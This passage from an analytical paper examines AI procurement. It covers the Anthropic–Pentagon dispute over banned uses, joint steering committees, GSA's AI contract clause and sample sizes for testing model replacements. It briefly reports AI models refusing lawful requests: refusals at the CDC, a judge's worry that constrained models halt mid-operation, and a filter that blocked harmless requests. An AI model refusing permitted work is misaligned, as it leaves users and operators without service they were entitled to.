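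### The agreement and its two bans

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the relationship, mostly from undisputed facts. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a group of models for national security work, through partner companies' platforms. In July 2025 the Pentagon also awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

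Anthropic restricts what its commercial customers do with Claude in three ways. It trains the model to follow certain values, runs safeguards that can intervene while harmful activity is happening, and requires customers to accept a usage policy. Claude Gov had weaker safeguards. They recorded risk scores that Anthropic could not see, and they could not block anything. Its usage policy was also looser, allowing offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

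Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these two bans and could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do. The companies that ran the platforms had accepted the policy, so for this work the Pentagon was in much the same position as a hospital that buys through an integrator.

### From a new platform to an ultimatum

In the autumn of 2025, the two sides began discussing another platform, GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and let it and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. From December to March, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, traded emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

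Amodei wrote that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, he objected partly because he thought AI made possible forms that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not have reassured him much.

On 9 January Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered his staff to put "any lawful use" into every Pentagon contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

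Anthropic refused on 26 February. Amodei accepted in a public statement that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic.

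Agencies with no stake in autonomous weapons lost access to Claude within days. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it almost at once, and the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended it on 3 March. The two sides were still negotiating on 4 March, the day Anthropic received its formal notice, when Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that "we are very close here".

### Two designations, two rulings

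The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two separate laws, so the company filed two cases, according to the legal site Lawfare. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She also struck down the President's government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on contractors, according to the New York Post's *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

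A week later Michael announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). The second designation was still in force because the federal appeals court in Washington had refused in April to suspend it. On 25 September that court upheld it by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), with Judge Gregory Katsas writing for the majority.

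| | California, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Whose interference the law covers | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the Pentagon acted, in the court's view | Anthropic had criticised it in public | Anthropic had refused a contract term the Pentagon thought essential |
| Whether Anthropic got a fair hearing | No, it was owed one beforehand | Yes, it got prompt notice and a chance to contest the decision |
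| Result | Unlawful | Lawful |

The wording of the two laws explains part of the split, since "any person" describes an American company more easily than "an adversary" does, but it doesn't explain the disagreement over motive. Motive matters to any supplier bargaining over a usage policy because the First Amendment protects criticism of the government but, in the majority's view, did not protect Anthropic from the consequences of refusing a clause.

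Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that it would probably grant the request. In three major cases since 2018, the full court had reversed rulings that sided with the executive.

### Is a developer's influence over its model a security risk?

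Katsas relied on three facts. Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into Claude. Those restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. And a dispute over whether the two bans covered an overseas military operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform when needed.

On this reasoning, a developer can be a risk even without secret access to the model, because the model might refuse a task in the middle of an operation because of how the developer trained it. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models could shut down unexpectedly and cause operations to fail.

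The evidence looked thinner in California. The government's lawyers repeatedly cited refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, but that agency was using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. The dispute about the overseas operation began with an Anthropic executive's remark to a software vendor. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to that use. Lin also found that Anthropic cannot alter, switch off or inspect a model once the Pentagon has it, and that the Pentagon and the cloud companies test each new version before approving it.

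Lin's findings answer the fear that Anthropic would turn Claude off during a battle. They don't fully answer Katsas's concern, because a model that nobody can alter may still refuse a request that the testers never tried. Each replacement model would also include whatever Anthropic had trained into it since the last one.

Every developer trains its models, so a supplier that signs an "any lawful use" clause can still deliver a model that refuses lawful requests. The government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government's remaining argument against Anthropic in particular was that it could not trust the company.

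Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, did not accept that Anthropic met the definition of a supply-chain risk, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The law lists sabotage, "maliciously" introducing an unwanted function and extracting data, then adds "or otherwise manipulate". If "manipulate" means something similar to the words before it, it covers only hostile acts, and a company that states its restrictions in a contract the buyer can read would fall outside the definition.

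A broader reading of the word could cover almost any choice a developer makes about its product. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words describe a different kind of threat. Anthropic says in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

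Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the government, thinks intent doesn't matter. In Thayer (2026), *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, he criticised the California decision for giving too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when the supplier of a critical system keeps control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another supplier, but a weaker reason to stop other companies using Claude in their work for the Pentagon, since it can test what they deliver.

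### Who decides at the border of a ban?

The contract addressed autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, since the usage policy banned both. The gap was in borderline cases, where somebody had to decide whether a particular operation was banned and whether to allow an exception. Michael said that at a meeting in December Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to get an exception. Anthropic was offering some flexibility, but Michael described this as demanding "an approval role in the operational decision chain".

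A list of banned uses normally leaves the residual control right with the buyer, who may do anything not on the list. An "any lawful use" clause does too, but makes the law the only limit. The two sides agreed about most uses but disputed who would interpret the exceptions, and each claimed that right. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. After the April ruling, Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that operational control belongs to the President and the Department, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Amodei denied wanting to run operations, but he did want Anthropic to judge what its model was ready for.

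In disputes over permitted uses, the developer prevails over most deployers because it runs the model and can cut off their access. With Claude Gov, the Pentagon and its contractors held the model, and Anthropic could not switch it off. If the Pentagon had quietly ignored the bans on certain uses, Anthropic might never have known. The Pentagon still fought to remove the bans, perhaps because its lawyers and contractors would have felt bound by them, or because officials feared that a company that insisted on such terms would train its next model to follow them.

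### Leaving with a penalty

No arbitrator ever considered what the bans meant. The legal blog Notice & Comment points out that the Pentagon could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement, but it used a rarely invoked security law. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer similarly argued at the hearing in May that a government that dislikes the model can choose not to buy it.

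The biotechnology contracts described earlier set in advance what it would cost to end the agreement, and the party that ended it could be made to pay. In Anthropic's case, the party that ended the agreement chose the penalty afterwards and imposed it on Anthropic. The agreement was worth at most $200 million, while Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

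A developer that would give up $500 million to keep a restriction won't drop it to save a $200 million contract. But if the buyer can add a $2 billion penalty, and the developer thinks there is an even chance that a court will cancel it, the expected loss rises to $1.2 billion. A developer that cared only about money would then give in. Anthropic refused despite the threat, so it either valued the two bans very highly or doubted that Hegseth would carry it out. Other suppliers have now seen that he would, and may decide it is safer to sign. Some might put less effort into models for the government, as the theory of hold-up predicts.

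The penalty also affected companies that had built on Claude. The Pentagon told its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and applied the ban to its contractors. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. CCIA, a trade association that backed Anthropic in court, complains about the resulting uncertainty for contractors in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

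A private deployer has no such weapon, and the hospital group might even have to pay to leave.

### Terms that might have contained the dispute

The parties could have defined the excluded uses more closely. For example, it is unclear whether an analyst who has Claude sort a purchased database of Americans' phone locations is conducting mass surveillance, or whether a weapon is autonomous when an officer approves fifty targets at once. The Pentagon might refuse to settle such questions in advance because the answers would bind it in unforeseen wars and other suppliers might ask for their own lists. A government purchasing clause overrides sellers' terms, so Anthropic would need its list in the negotiated contract as well as in its usage policy. Anthropic might worry that a precise definition is easier to get around, and that anything missing from the list would be allowed, including uses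 that only a later model makes possible.

The contract could send unclear cases to one named official on each side, with a deadline, and then to an arbitrator with a security clearance if they disagree. It is harder to decide whether the disputed use should continue during the review. If it continues, Anthropic's objection may come after the strike. If it stops, Anthropic has the veto that Hegseth refused to give it. The parties could set a different rule for each kind of use, since a surveillance project can usually wait a week but missile defence cannot. Michael would probably still have called this an approval role. Anthropic would also have had doubts, because it can't see how the Pentagon uses Claude and would depend on the Pentagon to bring cases forward.

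An orderly exit looks like the easiest of these terms to agree on, but both sides may have reasons to resist it. Amodei had offered to help with the transition, and the President's order allowed six months for it. The contract could have set that period, kept the existing usage policy in force until the end, and ruled out further sanctions for refusing new terms. But the government probably can't give up by contract the powers Congress gave it to protect national security, and the threat of a designation was useful to it in the negotiations. Anthropic might also hesitate to guarantee six more months of service, because a departing buyer has no future dealings to protect and so has less reason to respect bans when the developer can't check compliance.

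## Can a joint committee decide what the contract left open?

Much of the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was about who should decide borderline cases. Drug companies and the small firms that do research for them face such questions throughout an alliance, and many refer them to a joint steering committee.

Each company appoints a few members to the joint committee, and the contract lists what it may decide. The committee meets regularly and usually needs both sides to agree. Several contracts of the drug developer Vitae Pharmaceuticals, available in Law Insider's online library, give each side one collective vote, so neither can win by sending more people. A large collaboration may have separate committees for development, manufacturing and intellectual property, according to slides from Seton Hall Law.

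### Warner-Lambert and Ligand

In September 1999 the drug company Warner-Lambert hired Ligand, a much smaller biotechnology firm, to find drugs that act through the body's oestrogen receptors. Their contract is one of three that Gilson, Sabel and Scott (2009) examine in *Contracting for Innovation*. It sets out these steps:

1. For fifteen months Ligand searches for promising compounds, and Warner-Lambert provides most of the money. A committee of three people from each company, with a Ligand member in the chair, controls the research plan. It meets every quarter, and all its decisions must be unanimous. Both companies must promptly disclose what they discover.
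2. If the committee can't agree, the question goes to Ligand's chief executive and the president of Warner-Lambert's research division, who have a fixed period to settle it in good faith. If they fail, either company may go to court.
3. The project ends after the fifteen months unless Warner-Lambert gives at least a month's written notice that it wants to continue. Continuing means three more years of research and another fee for Ligand.
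4. Warner-Lambert can leave at either point, but it must then stay out of the field for a set period. If it leaves after the longer phase and soon takes one of the joint compounds towards human trials on its own, it owes Ligand royalties.
5. When the research is finished, the committee recommends compounds and then has no further role. Warner-Lambert alone decides which ones to develop, at its own expense. If it drops one, Ligand may develop it instead, with some exceptions.

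The committee governs only the research. Other biotechnology contracts give each decision to the side best placed to make it, which requires the parties to know roughly which decisions are coming. Gilson and colleagues argue that this does not work for joint research, because each result raises new questions and the side that ought to decide keeps changing. Once a compound exists, the choice is simply whether to develop it, and the contract can assign that choice to one company.

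The right in the last step deals with a problem of proof. Ligand might never learn whether Warner-Lambert dropped a compound because it looked weak or to bargain the royalties down. To use the right, Ligand only needs to judge whether the compound is worth developing and persuade another partner of that.

### Why meetings might build trust

Gilson and colleagues think that the duty to meet and share information matters more than any promise about results. Their clearest example is a five-year agreement made in 2001 between the farm machinery maker Deere and the engine parts maker Stanadyne. Deere did not have to buy any parts until it placed an order, and Stanadyne did not have to make any. But Stanadyne joined a programme in which Deere's staff score suppliers twice a year on quality, delivery, technical support, cost management and "wavelength", which includes attitude and responsiveness.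 Over the years each company learns what the other can do and how it behaves in a disagreement. A company that changed partners would have to learn all this again, so leaving becomes harder as time passes.

In the Warner-Lambert contract, the committee produces this knowledge. Because its members see the same data and can ask for more, one side is less likely to mistake an honest objection for bad faith. The members also have a reason to settle disputes themselves, since senior executives seldom think well of managers who escalate them.

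Suppose each quarterly meeting gives each side knowledge worth $5,000 that is useful only with this partner. The developer could gain $12,000 by retiring a version earlier than the committee agreed. If the deployer left in protest, the developer would lose $10,000 after two meetings or $15,000 after three. It would therefore break the agreement after two meetings but keep it after three.

A joint committee works only if both sides learn things they couldn't use or get elsewhere. When a hospital group tests a model, its doctors and engineers learn a lot that is useless with any other model, while the developer may learn almost nothing it couldn't get from another customer. The hospitals are then tied to the developer, which is still free to leave, and this is the ordinary hold-up problem. Even when each side depends on the other, the developer may guess that the hospitals will stay because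 they would also lose $15,000 by leaving. Gilson and colleagues acknowledge that two locked-in companies may try to bluff each other, but they expect the procedure for settling disputes to show each side early whether the other tends to cooperate or fight.

Anthropic and the Pentagon had both invested in Claude Gov, and their relationship still collapsed, so mutual investment is not enough on its own. Gilson and colleagues also warn that their three contracts may not be typical. They worked from contract texts, mostly ones that companies had filed with the US securities regulator, which show a committee's rules but not how its members behaved. Behavior can differ greatly from the rules, as it did when ALZA's researchers bypassed Ciba-Geigy's managers.

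### What else a committee does

Jennejohn (2020), in *Braided Agreements and New Frontiers for Relational Contract Theory*, looked for the same pattern in American weapons buying. In a procedure called alpha contracting, the Department of Defense picks one supplier and they write the specification and proposal together. For the Joint Stand-Off Weapon, a board with five main members from each side had to approve every change to the draft contract. Another board handled the cost estimates, and a panel of senior officers and company executives oversaw both.

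Defence studies credit the procedure with building trust, though these are largely the military's assessments of its own method. Jennejohn considers the committees significant because the partners set up a formal structure even though they had often worked together before and expected to again. They could have relied on the prospect of future business, as the backers of a Civil War warship did when a naval officer privately assured them that the Navy would not let them suffer under a harsh refund clause.

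Jennejohn mostly supports Gilson and colleagues, but he criticises them for explaining committees almost entirely by the danger that one company will exploit the other. Unanimity also gives each company a veto, which it can use to steer research away from its own patents or to stop its partner licensing a jointly owned invention to a competitor. A committee also helps coordinate complicated work, because a few people can specialise in the joint project while everyone else does other things. Without these other purposes, Jennejohn argues, it is hard to see why alliances in the same industry design their committees so differently.

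The criticism holds up fairly well. A 2004 agreement between Genelabs and Gilead required its patent committee, which decided unanimously, to continue after the research programme ended. By then neither company had much left to learn about the other as a research partner, but both still had patents to protect.

The larger studies also point towards coordination. *Mechanisms of hybrid governance* (Reuer and Devarakonda, 2016) analysed biopharmaceutical alliances and found committees more likely where the partners had a greater need to adapt together. *Knowledge sharing and safeguarding in R&D collaborations* (Devarakonda and Reuer, 2018) found that committees help knowledge pass between partners within the scope of the alliance, which fits either explanation. Companies choose whether to have a committee, so comparing alliances shows where committees appear more reliably than it shows what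 they cause. Alliances that already expect to share a lot of knowledge may be more likely to set one up.

Jennejohn's version is more encouraging for deployers, because a committee that mainly coordinates could still help a hospital group line up a model's retirement with its doctors' calendar, even if the developer could easily replace the hospitals as customers. If committees worked only by making each side dependent on the other, few AI customers would benefit from one.

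### Who decides when the committee can't

A committee that needs consensus can deadlock, so the contract has to say what happens then. Warner-Lambert and Ligand left a deadlock to their executives and then the courts. Other contracts give one party the final decision. Law Insider's *Common use of Steering Committee Clause in Contracts* includes a manufacturing agreement between the biotechnology company Xencor and a partner called BII. If the two chief executives cannot settle a dispute, Xencor's chief executive decides questions about the product or process. This power does not cover BII's factory or production schedule, and Xencor cannot use it to impose extra expenses on BII. In another clause on Law Insider, the company that licenses a drug has the final say on operations that concern only its own territory.

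In *Hybrid administrative interfaces*, Hanisch, Reuer and colleagues (2024) found that biopharmaceutical partners were more likely to give authority to a committee when they were worried about coordinating their work. They were more likely to let authority over a disputed matter revert to one company when a stalemate would be costly or the stakes were high. In the terms used earlier, the partners share the residual control right while they agree, and one of them gets it back when they don't.

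Reversion speeds up decisions but weakens the committee. A company that knows it will win a deadlock has less reason to compromise, and the other side's vote may only let it delay the decision. The limits in the Xencor clause therefore matter, because they stop the winner from passing the cost of its decision to the loser.

Leaving out a final decision-maker is also risky. In *A Practical Solution to Life Sciences Joint Venture Disputes*, Bass describes partners who escalate a dispute to their chief executives and have no further way to resolve it. In one of his scenarios, the head of a young company politely ignores the larger partner's advice and files a faulty application with both European and American regulators.

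### A model-change committee

The weapons board offers a good pattern for AI because it copied an engineering practice. An engineer who strengthens a missile's body may spoil its aerodynamics without realising, so a board drawn from every discipline reviews each change. Similarly, a developer that adjusts a safety filter can't tell that the new filter stops a hospital's summaries from mentioning opioid doses, and the hospital has no way to anticipate the change.

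Another contract that Gilson and colleagues describe gave the buyer a veto. After Apple sold a Colorado factory to the manufacturer SCI in 1996, SCI needed Apple's written consent to change a component, material or process in the computers it made there for Apple. SCI had to explain how the change would affect cost and schedule, and Apple could ask for samples. A hospital group can reasonably ask an AI developer for a similar explanation and samples, but it can't expect a veto, because SCI made those computers only for Apple, while thousands of customers share a model.

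The committee's remit should therefore cover only what the developer can vary for one customer. For the hospital group, it might look like this:

| Question | What the committee decides | If the two sides can't agree |
|---|---|---|
| How serious is the change? | Whether the hospitals need no test, a retest on an agreed set of notes or a new safety approval | The hospitals decide how much to test |
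| Do they need more time? | Up to three more months of the old version, at a price fixed at signing | They get one month |
| Should the old version come back? | A rollback within 30 days of a change | The hospitals decide, unless the developer gives a written safety reason |
| Should anyone limit use for now? | Temporary limits, such as no summaries for intensive care until the retest is done | The more cautious side prevails for 30 days |

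Each side would appoint three members and have one vote. The hospitals would need a doctor, an engineer and someone who can commit money, and the developer would need at least one person with a say over computing capacity. If the developer sent only account managers who pass on requests, the committee would be pointless. The committee would meet every quarter and within a week of any notice, since quarterly meetings alone would be too slow for a model like gemini-3.7-flash, which Google replaced after eight weeks. If the two sides disagreed, one named executive from each would have five working days to resolve it before the last column applied.

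Suppose the hospitals had had such a committee when OpenAI announced on 14 October 2026 that it would retire their version of GPT-4o. The committee meets the next week, and by mid-November the doctors have found that gpt-6-luna puts allergies in the last line. The committee agrees that the replacement needs a new safety approval, which the hospitals expect to finish in early February. The hospitals ask for another month, and OpenAI's members refuse because the capacity is expensive. The executives can't agree either, so the hospitals get their month at the agreed price, and GPT-4o keeps writing summaries until 14 February. OpenAI still retires the model for everyone else on the date it chose.

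The committee should have no power over safety suspensions, and it would not have helped on the day Anthropic withdrew Fable 5. But when the model returned with a new filter, the committee could have decided whether customers should retest it before relying on it again.

Lawyers already recommend parts of this approach. National Law Review's *Updating the Boilerplate and Post-Signature Governance* (2026) advises buyers to ask for regular business reviews, escalation through "governance forums", model rollback and a way to update the agreement after major model changes. This advice is written for buyers, so it doesn't show whether developers accept these terms. A business review is also weaker than a committee, because the developer can hear the buyer's objections and still do as it planned.

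Some large customers may have negotiated joint committees in private. Microsoft and OpenAI agreed in 2025 that an expert panel would verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached artificial general intelligence, but the panel decides only that question and doesn't manage model changes.

### Deployers too small for a committee

A committee takes up staff time that a developer could use elsewhere. If each of its three members spends two days on each of four meetings, including preparation, that is 24 working days a year, or $24,000 at $1,000 a day. A customer that spends $100,000 a year at a 30 per cent margin gives the developer $30,000 in profit, and the committee would use up most of it. For a customer that spends $5 million at the same margin, the committee would cost less than 2 per cent of the profit.

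Committees are therefore realistic for cloud platforms, large government departments, big integrators and deployers that commission their own model. The six hospitals probably don't qualify. If they bought through the firm that supplies their medical-records software, that firm might qualify, and the hospitals could ask it to consult them before it votes. But its interests would differ from theirs. The firm may prefer to move all its customers to the new model on one day, including those that have not finished testing.

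Smaller deployers could share a seat on the committee. A customer council for hospitals, for example, could maintain a common set of test notes, test every new model on it and tell the developer what got worse. The developer would have one body to talk to, and all the members would learn of a broken promise at once. A council would have no vote unless the developer granted one, and a developer that picked the members could pick friendly ones. Members that compete would have to keep their prices and product plans out of the discussion.

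Confidentiality is a problem for any of these bodies. Jennejohn simulated how a new technology spreads through a network of contracts like the one in biotechnology, where Pfizer had 2,630 links to other companies and most companies had one or two. The technology reached the whole network in about 20 steps when it started at a company in the centre, and in more than 40 when it started at one on the edge. The simulation leaves out legal barriers to sharing, so it exaggerates the danger. But a large AI developer is at the centre of a similar network, and a deployer that explains its product in detail to a committee may be giving that information to a future competitor.

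An independent reviewer could hear confidential details from both sides without passing them on. The American Arbitration Association's *Model Agreement Among Parties and Life Sciences Dispute Review Board* provides for neutral members who serve for the whole contract and meet the parties twice a year for updates. Members may not act as a lawyer or consultant to either side. The association also has a single-member version, which would be cheaper. Reviewers who follow a contract from the start can see evidence while it is fresh, so they may be able to settle factual questions, such as whether the summaries gradually got worse, that an arbitrator appointed two years later could not.

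In AI, one reviewer could serve many customers of the same model. If a reviewer cost $60,000 a year and 200 deployers shared the bill, each would pay $300. The reviewer could run an agreed test before and after each change and rule on whether the difference was large enough to entitle customers to more time. Each ruling would apply to all of them, so the developer would have to argue the point only once. But the developer would have more at stake in each ruling and might refuse to accept a reviewer it could not overrule. Deployers would do better to share the fee with the developer than to let the developer pay it all, since a reviewer who depends on one side for income may be reluctant to rule against it.

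## How can a deployer learn of a change and test the replacement?

A reviewer can compare a model before and after a change only if somebody reports the change and both versions are still running. Under standard terms, a hospital group has no clear contractual right to either. US federal agencies now have such a right, within limits. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for much of the federal government, published a draft clause on AI, GSAR 552.239-7001. It revised the draft in June and issued the final text in late September. Zava wants private buyers to copy this clause.

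### What the clause gives a buyer

The clause applies when an agency buys a large language model, or a chatbot, agent or document tool that has one as a material feature, and government data goes in or comes out. It doesn't cover AI that the seller uses only internally, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). The duties fall on the contractor, the company that signs with the government, which may be the developer or an integrator. The agency is the deployer.

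The contractor must notify the government within seven calendar days of identifying a material change that increases bias, weakens safety guardrails or makes the output less accurate. The notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and what harm it found. The final wording improves on GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), under which a fall in performance arguably counted only if it came from weaker guardrails. Fable 5 came back with a stricter filter that blocked more harmless requests. The March wording might have missed that change, but the final wording probably covers it.

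Before it discontinues or replaces a model, the contractor must also use "reasonable efforts" to give the agency the successor and its documentation while the old model still runs. This evaluation window lasts at least 30 calendar days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. Anthropic promises 60 days' notice in its documentation, and OpenAI promises six months. But GSA's periods are in the contract, so the seller can't change them alone, and they cover access to the successor as well as notice. If Google had sold gemini-3.7-flash to an agency under this clause, it would have had to try to provide at least 15 days with the successor. Its changelog had no entry before the redirect.

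The March draft did not define major and minor versions. Developers choose their own version numbers, so a seller could call a new model a minor update and halve the window. A private buyer could avoid disputes over which updates are minor by asking for 30 days whenever the weights change.

The agency may also run its own automated benchmarks on the system as configured for its users. Developers' published scores come from other configurations, without the agency's instructions or filters. The March draft let GSA keep its test questions secret, which keeps a seller from tuning its model to them but also makes a bad result hard to contest. The June draft required the government to reveal a benchmark only if it cited the results to justify acting against the contractor (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*).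 A hospital group could offer its developer the same terms.

If the clause conflicts with the seller's policies, terms of service or click-through agreements, the clause prevails because GSA puts it in the schedule of supplies and services, the part of a federal contract that ranks above the rest. The hospital group could get much the same protection by writing an evaluation window into its order form.

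Contracts signed before autumn 2026 may not include any of this. GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, an agency-wide departure from its published regulations that lasts until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rule. Koses (2026), in *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*, explains how such deviations take effect. Contracting officers had to use the GSA clause in new solicitations from 19 October 2026. They may add it to an existing contract "with appropriate consideration", meaning the contractor gets something in return.

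### What sellers objected to

Sellers objected most to being responsible for companies they don't control. Under the March draft, a contractor that used another company's model was responsible for that company's compliance. According to Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, the June draft required contractors to pass the draft's duties down the whole supply chain, including to companies with no part in the main contract.

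Most contractors integrate or use someone else's model and can't make its developer change its standard terms, as the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement argued on behalf of companies that sell to the government in *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). The Coalition asked GSA to excuse a contractor when the model's developer refuses to cooperate, and to let the clause override sellers' terms only on the security, integrity and confidentiality of government data. BSA, a software industry group, wanted to exempt companies that provide a model as a service unless they build custom systems for the government. The contractors' association PSC (2026) called the clause's duties unworkable for developers that publish their weights.

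GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer and changed a good deal:

| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | AI capabilities in general | Contracts in which a language model processes government data | Purchases in which a language model is a material feature |
| Contractor's duty regarding the model's developer | Answer for its compliance | Exercise due diligence over it | Use best efforts to vet it, if it handles government data |
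| Government's right to suspend use | Until the contractor fixes the performance problem | Until the contractor fixes the performance problem | At any time |
| Contractor's liability for removal costs after termination for cause | Reasonable costs, for breaking the "unbiased AI principles" | Limited by a cap | At most 25 per cent of the affected order |

*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports most of the final changes. The new rule on passing duties down resembles a request from Nvidia, which wrote that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". A developer counts as a subcontractor if it runs a model on its own servers for an integrator, because it then handles the agency's data, but not if the integrator downloads the weights. The integrator still has to persuade a developer that hosts the model to accept the duties.

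GSA gave up less of its power. It kept the clause's precedence over sellers' terms and widened its right to suspend use. But while the March version required the contractor to provide tools for the government's automated benchmarks, the final clause requires only best efforts to do so.

The other dispute was over politics. The March draft listed "unbiased AI principles", which barred sellers from building ideological judgements into a model's output. The final clause mostly drops the term and calls for reasonable efforts at accuracy and objectivity. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, responded with "Hallelujah" in Will's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (2026). But the government may still test for "unsolicited ideological content", and Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation,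 a digital rights group, said she did not know exactly what that meant. A vague test lets a buyer fail any model it wants to stop using, so a private developer would be right to refuse one. A measurable limit, such as serious errors in at most 3 per cent of summaries, is easier to agree on.

### Where these rights run out

Zava doesn't read "reasonable efforts" as a guarantee of access. A contractor could fail to provide access and claim, for example, that it had too few computers to run both models, and the agency would have to disprove this with facts that only the contractor has. A private buyer could ask for an absolute duty to provide access, with named exceptions such as a government order, and a fixed payment for each day without access.

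Notice of a harmful change can come long after the change. Suppose the hospitals produce 1,000 summaries a day, and on 1 March a new filter raises the share with a serious error from 2 to 3 per cent. The developer identifies the problem on 31 March and reports it on 7 April, which meets the deadline. By then the model has written 37,000 summaries with the filter in place, and about 370 more of them contain a serious error than would have without it. A developer that tests less will also identify fewer problems and have less to report.

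GSA could have asked for advance notice of planned changes. Its March draft required 30 days' notice before a contractor added or materially changed a service provider. A hospital group could ask for 30 days' notice before any planned change to filters, defaults or infrastructure, and same-day notice of an emergency fix. The developer would object that it makes many small changes, so the parties would need to exclude the ones it has tested and found harmless. The hospitals would then depend on the developer's tests again, but the developer would have to run them to use the exclusion.

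The window also opens only when the contractor discontinues or replaces a model, which is product drift. Adding a filter to the same model is version drift, which does not open the window. The agency then gets only the notice, and there may be no successor to compare.

An integrator can offer even less when another company controls the retirement. It need only pass on that company's notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor once it is available. The March draft did not allow this. Five business days are usually a calendar week, which is tolerable when Anthropic gives 60 days' notice. But Google announced the shutdown of Gemini 3 Pro Preview only eleven days ahead, so an agency could have learned of it with four days left. Together AI may redirect a model on three days' notice, so an integrator could tell the agency after the switch and still comply.

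Zava's remedy is to ask for the original notice along with the integrator's migration dates. The deployer can do better if it knows which model the integrator uses, because developers publish their models' retirement dates. If the contract named the model and required the integrator to report any switch, the hospitals could monitor the developer's page themselves.

### How much can a window reveal?

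Suppose the hospitals get their window, and GPT-4o makes a serious error, such as leaving out an allergy, in 2 per cent of summaries. To find out whether the replacement is worse, they need enough notes to tell a real difference from luck, because each model's error count will vary somewhat from one batch of notes to another.

Statisticians fix two risks in advance. Here the hospitals accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when the models are equally good, and they want an 80 per cent chance (called power) of catching a real rise of a given size. If p₁ is the old error rate and p₂ the new one, the number of notes to grade for each version is roughly

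n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1−p₁) + p₂(1−p₂)] / (p₂−p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. For a rise from 2 to 3 per cent, the bracket is 0.0196 + 0.0291 and the denominator is 0.0001, so n is about 3,800 for each version. In a 15-day window, the hospitals would have to grade about 250 summaries a day for each version. At three minutes a summary, grading both versions would take 380 hours of doctors' time.

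Detecting a rise to 4 per cent takes less than a third as many notes, because the difference is twice as large. The hospitals would need about 1,140 notes per version, or 76 a day for 15 days, and 114 hours.

Most deployers can't grade 250 notes a day, so how much they can detect depends on the length of the window. The next table assumes the doctors grade 50 notes a day for each version, which takes about five hours.

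| Window | Notes graded per version | Smallest new error rate the test catches 80 per cent of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 days (GSA, minor version) | 750 | 4.6% |
| 30 days (GSA, major version) | 1,500 | 3.7% |
| 60 days (Anthropic's stated minimum) | 3,000 | 3.1% |
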